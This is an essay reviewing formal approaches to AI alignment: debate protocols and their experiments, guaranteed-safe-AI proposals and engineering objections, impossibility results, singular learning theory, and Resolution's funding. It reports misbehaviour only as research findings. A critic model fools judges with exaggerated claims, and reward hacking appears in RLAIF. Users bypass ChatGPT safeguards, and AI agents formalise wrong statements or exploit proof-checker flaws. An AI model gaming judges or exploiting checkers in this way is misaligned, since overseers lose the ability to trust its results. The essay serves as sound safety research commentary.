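The first experiments gave the debaters more information than the judge, because no machine could yet reason better than a person in ordinary language. In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, using a small neural network as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when they were random and 85.2% when the debaters chose them. In these debates, the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the debate, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

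Later researchers tested debate on stories the judge had not read, and compared it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes one such project that hired half of New York University's debating team. In a 2023 study of human debates by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

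According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), earlier attempts to train models to debate had not significantly increased the judge's accuracy, and the training it describes was the first to do so.

The best recent evidence about training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper by Brown-Cohen and Kenton. Models were trained to solve competition mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. When the judge scored each solution on its own, its scores kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. When a second model criticised each solution before the judge decided, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's opinion alone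 and training on the correct answers.

The critic pointed out specific mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. When its criticisms had no length limit, it fooled the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require the critic to be honest, because they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. This is a reasonable way to train a solver, but it departs from the 2018 proposal, in which nobody has to lie and honesty is supposed to be the best strategy for both sides. The length limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

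*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* studies these effects with less compute by generating several attempts and keeping the one that does best with the judge, instead of training the debaters. Choosing among ten attempts raised accuracy by 20–40%. Where the selected attempts began to fool the judge, further rounds of debate helped. But improving both debaters together worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving the solver against a fixed critic. If this holds more widely, most of the benefit comes from having a critic rather than from the contest between two improving players that the theorem describes.

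The judge's ability also matters, as expected in the 2018 paper. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics problems only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Pairs that met this condition included Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5, a judge only slightly weaker than the debaters. Such pairs provide little evidence about whether debate would help a person judge a machine far more capable than they are.

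In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate directly by training language models to play it on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported a failure of incentives. Their experiment suggests that a protocol can have the right equilibrium in theory and still not produce the right behaviour in training.

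### What short debates can test

Irving observed in 2026 that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of debate, which is relevant to all of these results. The theorem needs debaters who can follow a disagreement down to something the judge can check. If each turn independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that the whole debate is sound is below half after 14 turns and below 1% after 100, the number of rounds in the larger prime-counting game.

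One could conclude that the formal model does not describe present systems. In that case, it gives developers little reason to expect debate to work now, and the gains at DeepMind need a different explanation, such as the ordinary value of having someone look for mistakes. Irving concludes instead that present systems can't yet test the formal model. On his view, the fact that a system hasn't defeated a debate with an obfuscated argument isn't reassuring either, because the system may be unable to sustain a long argument.

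Both conclusions fit the evidence, and they are compatible. But a theorist could use Irving's to dismiss any disappointing experiment. Irving could avoid this problem by saying in advance what should happen as models improve. For instance, he might predict that once models can sustain 20 turns without losing accuracy, liars will start to win with obfuscated arguments under the older rules but not under prover-estimator debate. Researchers could also test the newer protocols with people, who can already argue for hours. Barnes's team tested the older rules this way and within about a year found a problem that the theory had assumed would not occur.

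## From a theorem to assurance about a real system

Suppose a team trains a neural network to control an insulin pump. The network reads the patient's blood glucose and chooses a dose. In the team's model of the body, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 2 millimoles per litre, and nothing else changes it. Glucose below 4 is dangerous. If the reading is *g* and the dose is never more than (*g* − 4)/2, the team can prove that glucose never falls below 4. At a reading of 10, the limit is 3 units, which brings glucose down to 4.

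The proof is correct, but the patient could still come to harm in at least three ways.

- The specification may not express what the team meant. It rules out low glucose but not high glucose, so a controller that never gives any insulin satisfies it perfectly, and would kill a patient whose body makes none.
- The world model may leave out something important. After a long run, a unit of insulin might lower glucose by 3 instead of 2. The 3 units that the theorem allows would then take the patient from 10 to 1.
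- The trained network may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem is about controllers that respect the limit at every reading. The network may have respected it on all 10,000 test readings and still exceed it on the next one.

The problem with the network is easy to solve with a few lines of ordinary code that cut any dose above the limit. The team can prove that this code works without knowing anything about the network. But the code enforces whatever limit the team wrote down, so it doesn't help with the missing rule about high glucose or with the run. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes adding explicit rules of this kind to AI training. It likewise distinguishes ordinary training, which can make a behaviour very unlikely, from a formal rule, which excludes the behaviour but only within the modelled system.

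### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the most ambitious programme for getting from proofs to real systems. It proposes that an AI system come with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Without a world model, one can prove things only about the system's outputs, such as the size of a drug dose, and not about their effects on the patient.

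Where possible, the world model should allow for a wider range of outcomes than will actually occur. For example, the team could assume that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by anything from 1 to 4. The limit at a reading of 10 is then 1.5 units, which is safe even after the run. On an ordinary day the same dose lowers glucose only to 7, so the extra safety makes the treatment worse.

The guarantee can also vary in strength. The strongest is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of harm. The weakest of these is an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate as the verifier gets more computing time.

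Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. If a self-driving car goes a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only if conditions stay the same, and people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Even under constant conditions, "probably" overstates the evidence, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure.

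They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because engineers calculate loads and add a margin, and they learned a lot from earlier collapses.

The demonstrations so far are small. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. A program extracted the network's method as ordinary Python code, and his group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The code replaces the untrustworthy network, and this approach works because everyone agrees what addition is. Around early 2025, defenders of the programme accepted that it had no compelling demonstrations yet and said that projects funded by ARIA and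 others would be the test. There still seems to be no public example of a general-purpose language model with a guarantee of this kind.

### Objections from engineering

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software had no internal bugs of certain kinds. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

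The dangers that worry people most are also much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to limit the risk that a DNA synthesis machine makes something harmful. Dickson thinks predicting what a new virus would do to a person requires simulating both for years. In 2022 a leading group simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, and scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

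Defenders have two main replies. The first, from Agustin Martinez Suñe, is that Dickson misdescribes the programme, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm, so nobody has to prove a failure rate of zero. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection about modelling. If the team leaves exercise out of its model, its estimate of the risk will be wrong whether it is zero or 1%.

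The other reply is that a property can be much narrower and still be useful. One could try to prove that a machine will never synthesise any pathogen on a given list, which is mostly a claim about its software and doesn't require simulating bodies. I think this is the better reply, though biologists would still have to write the list, and somebody could design a dangerous virus that isn't on it.

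A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the original proposal, found it laughable to claim that anyone could make world models both cautious enough to be safe and precise enough to be useful. The commenter liked the idea of monitoring systems while they run, but thought a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show when the model has failed. An insulin pump, for example, could sound an alarm whenever glucose fell faster than the model allowed. Another commenter thought much of the programme was too immature to help soon, but that AI could already help make ordinary software more secure. Even Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours verified software, though he denies that it can replace other safety work.

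### What impossibility results rule out

A system can have a safety property that cannot be proved from a given set of axioms. "This program never does X" is a claim about the ordinary whole numbers, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any reasonable set of axioms leaves some true claims of this kind unprovable. Some people argue that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system really has. They are mistaken, because that theorem covers only statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms.

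*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

The general argument is short. Suppose a gatekeeper had a method that would eventually confirm every safe program and never confirm an unsafe one.

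1. Take any harmless program and add an instruction to open the safe when it finishes. The new program is safe exactly when the original runs forever.
2. The gatekeeper's method would therefore eventually confirm every program that runs forever.
3. Anyone can confirm that a program finishes by running it until it does.
4. By doing both at once, one could find out whether any program finishes. Turing proved that no general method can do this.

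Violations of a rule such as "never open the safe" are easier to confirm than compliance, because anyone who watches the program for long enough will see them. For a rule such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", no general method can confirm either compliance or violation. Limiting how long programs can run makes every rule checkable, but a checker that is always right needs nearly that much time for some programs.

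A gatekeeper can still accept only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would then refuse some safe programs, including the one about Goldbach's conjecture, but that is a minor loss. Pérez-Acle says that gatekeeping isn't hopeless, and simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases come mainly from adversaries. That is less reassuring if the AI writing the programs is the adversary, but a gatekeeper who insists on proofs is still safe.

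*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models that can run code. An agent might run a harmless program and then, if it finishes, a dangerous one. No algorithm can predict for every such agent whether it will reach the dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can make the prediction, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question that ideal debaters could settle for a quick judge. Agents that are provably safe alone can also be unsafe together, so verifying them one at a time isn't enough. The theorems show that no method can verify all agents. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because a particular agent could still be verifiable, especially if it was designed to make verification easy.

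Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works on all such networks. But Großmann adds that these worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

Other impossibility results are about what we want from AI. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that advises people publicly and can't tell defenders from attackers. Each contest between a defender and an attacker is zero-sum, and both may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. But once the defender's best strategy is public, the attacker can usually find his own by solving linear equations. So an AI that always tells defenders everything they need does the same for attackers.

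This result rules out perfect help for defenders, but an AI can still be useful to them. In another of their examples, there are four equally likely situations. In two of them the defender wins if she makes the right choice, whatever the attacker does, and in the other two the attacker wins if he makes the right choice. Each side wins half the time if the AI says nothing, and also if it always reveals the situation. If it reveals the situation only when the defender's choice matters, she wins three-quarters of the time. Mattsson and colleagues also point out that developers can drop the assumption that the AI can't tell users apart, as they already do when they give new models only to approved organisations.

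A proof that a task requires a lot of information can be mistaken for a proof that it can't be done in practice. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises a theorem that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable because an AI would need too much information to identify them. According to the author, training on a large body of text doesn't avoid this requirement, which applies wherever the information comes from. A reader accepted this but replied that a language model's training text already contains about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store. Both may be right, since the theorem sets a minimum amount of information and the reader thinks developers have already supplied much of it.

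### Guarantees that depend on training

Resolution, the theory organisation, aims for asymptotic guarantees for alignment methods, a weaker goal than a verified system. It isn't trying to prove these guarantees for neural networks. It plans to assume that training has certain properties, prove that a method such as debate is then safe enough, and change real training to fit the assumptions as closely as possible. Its founders accept that the assumptions may never hold strictly.

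A standard result in learning theory shows why they don't start from networks. Suppose a learner chooses one of *H* possible rules, and the rule makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen examples. With 95% confidence, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(ln *H* + 3)/*n*.

For a million possible rules, about 1,700 examples are enough to bring this below 1%. A network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the same bound requires over a trillion examples. Real networks often generalise well from far fewer, so counting the possible settings does not explain why they work. The formula also applies only to new examples from the same source, so it does not cover the patient who has just taken up running.

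### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many settings of a network produce the same behaviour. For example, a tiny network might have two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and multiply its input by both. Only their product affects the result, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 gives the same output as *a* = 1 and *b* = 6, and the network behaves as if it had only one adjustable number.

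The theory therefore replaces the count of adjustable numbers with a quantity called the learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of settings whose average error is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. λ is usually *d*/2 if *d* adjustable numbers have a single best setting, but it is smaller if many settings are equally good. For the tiny network, λ is ½ instead of 1.

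An ideal Bayesian learner with *n* examples favours the kind of solution with the smallest value of

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the average error. Suppose a crude solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a better one has an error of 0.09 and a λ of 50. With 10,000 examples the crude solution scores about 1,046 and the better one about 1,361, so the learner prefers the crude one. With 100,000 examples the scores are about 10,058 and 9,576, and it prefers the better one. It switches at about 49,000 examples, and around that point its behaviour may change abruptly.

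If "get the coin" and "run to the end of the level" fit the training levels equally well, the theory predicts that training is more likely to select the goal with the smaller λ, and that more levels of the same kind increase this difference. Some power-seeking arguments assume instead that training is equally likely to select any goal that fits the data. In principle, researchers could calculate how likely each goal is rather than make this assumption.

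In practice they are a long way from doing so for goals. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while developers train networks by making many small adjustments, and nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network. But researchers can estimate it near the settings a network has reached. When they did this throughout a small language model's training, the estimate changed in stages that roughly matched what the model was learning, such as common pairs of words and, later, how to copy earlier patterns. Resolution says that Timaeus, whose researchers helped found Resolution, has connected the theory to practical applications in models with billions of adjustable numbers. Resolution expects the theory to show when developers should intervene in training, but not what behaviour they should aim for.

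### Heuristic arguments

A complete proof about a large network may be too long to be practical. Some critics note that a theorem about a model with 175 billion adjustable numbers takes about 175 gigabytes just to state, although a smaller network might have the same abilities. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, is therefore looking for arguments that explain a network's behaviour without proving it.

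A heuristic argument of this kind treats two things as independent until somebody gives a reason not to. Suppose the pump's network gives a dangerous dose only if two internal signals are both very high, and each is that high once in 10,000 readings. If the team presumes the signals are independent, it estimates the chance of a dangerous dose at one in 100 million, which it could not have learned from 10,000 tests. If somebody then notices that a warm sensor raises both signals, the team has to revise the estimate. A valid proof never needs revising in this way, but a heuristic argument can be much shorter.

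For this to work in general, surprising regularities must have explanations that people can find and check. In 2025 the center turned this hope into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which match each string of bits with a unique output string of the same length. For a circuit that works on strings of 60 bits, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, about a million of these would produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. It would be an enormous coincidence if none did. The conjecture is that, for circuits of this kind of any size, every such coincidence has a fairly short explanation that a computer can check quickly, while for at least 99% of random circuits the same check would reject every proposed explanation.

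If something similar is true of neural networks, a network that never behaves catastrophically should have a checkable reason for it. But the conjecture is about circuits and does not provide a method for language models, and early tests of practical methods gave mixed results. In 2024 two of the center's researchers, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular rare output. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than ordinary sampling, but searching for inputs that caused the output worked better still.

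### A large bet on theory

Institutions have now put a lot of money into these approaches. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which Resolution now values at £30 million, funds research by many separate groups. Resolution wants to bring theorists and engineers together in one organisation, with 40 to 80 staff within two years. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding, under the name Sequent, to June 2026. Geoffrey Irving and others came to Resolution from the institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project.

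Resolution and Coefficient Giving both confirm the $160 million grant, which Resolution says it got six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. The grant is less than a sixth of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and security this year.

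The founders describe their projects as bets that could all fail. They call their own theories and proofs "toy", and say that even after a formal proof, another experiment could increase their confidence. They say that no theory non-profit has yet changed how companies build the most capable models, and that they want to do this within two or three years.

This is a reasonable gamble if one takes short timelines seriously, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is working. Resolution would count a convincing demonstration that alignment is difficult as a useful result, so a lack of solutions won't show whether the gamble has failed. Keeping a table of the assumptions behind each alignment method might help. Progress would then mean replacing broad assumptions, such as "training never produces strategic behaviour", with better-supported ones.

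### When proofs become cheap

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation. AI agents have been good enough at programming to run experiments since late 2025, and AI models have recently done original mathematics. Resolution's founders cite as their main example the refutation of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. They think theory is especially suited to automation because it offers better ways to filter out bad work.

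They also say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Given the team's original specification, a prover could show in seconds that a pump that never gives insulin is safe. A thousand more computer-checked theorems about the same specification wouldn't make the patient any safer, because somebody would still have to notice that the specification is wrong.

In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) studied what AI agents do when they can choose what to work on. They replayed the histories of nine projects in which people had written proofs in Lean, and repeatedly asked three AI agents to take the next step. In Lean, the word "sorry" marks a missing proof. Between 59% and 92% of the existing entries that the agents changed contained "sorry", compared with 19% of those that people changed.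 People worked more on the densely connected middle of the argument, added more than twice as many new entries as the most active agent, and deleted at least eight times as many.

This suggests that the agents mostly finished arguments that people had planned. It is weaker evidence about what the agents can do, because their instructions were very brief and a marked gap looks like a request for help. Gyevnár and DeDeo also cite cases where AI systems formalised the wrong statement or exploited a flaw in the proof checker. Formalising the wrong statement is more dangerous because the proof may still be valid, while a flaw in the checker can be repaired.

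Bowkis and colleagues discuss related worries in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. As Resolution explains the problem, language models make mistakes, and some are very hard to catch when research depends on judgement about what is worth doing. This could happen even if the AI is honestly trying to help.

Proofs that take little effort can still help people choose definitions. The team could use a prover to look for the strangest controller that satisfies its specification, and would probably soon find the pump that never gives insulin. The team would then add a rule about high glucose and search again. A prover is much less help with the patient who goes for a run, because nothing in the team's definitions implies that exercise changes the effect of insulin. Somebody has to discover that by measuring patients.
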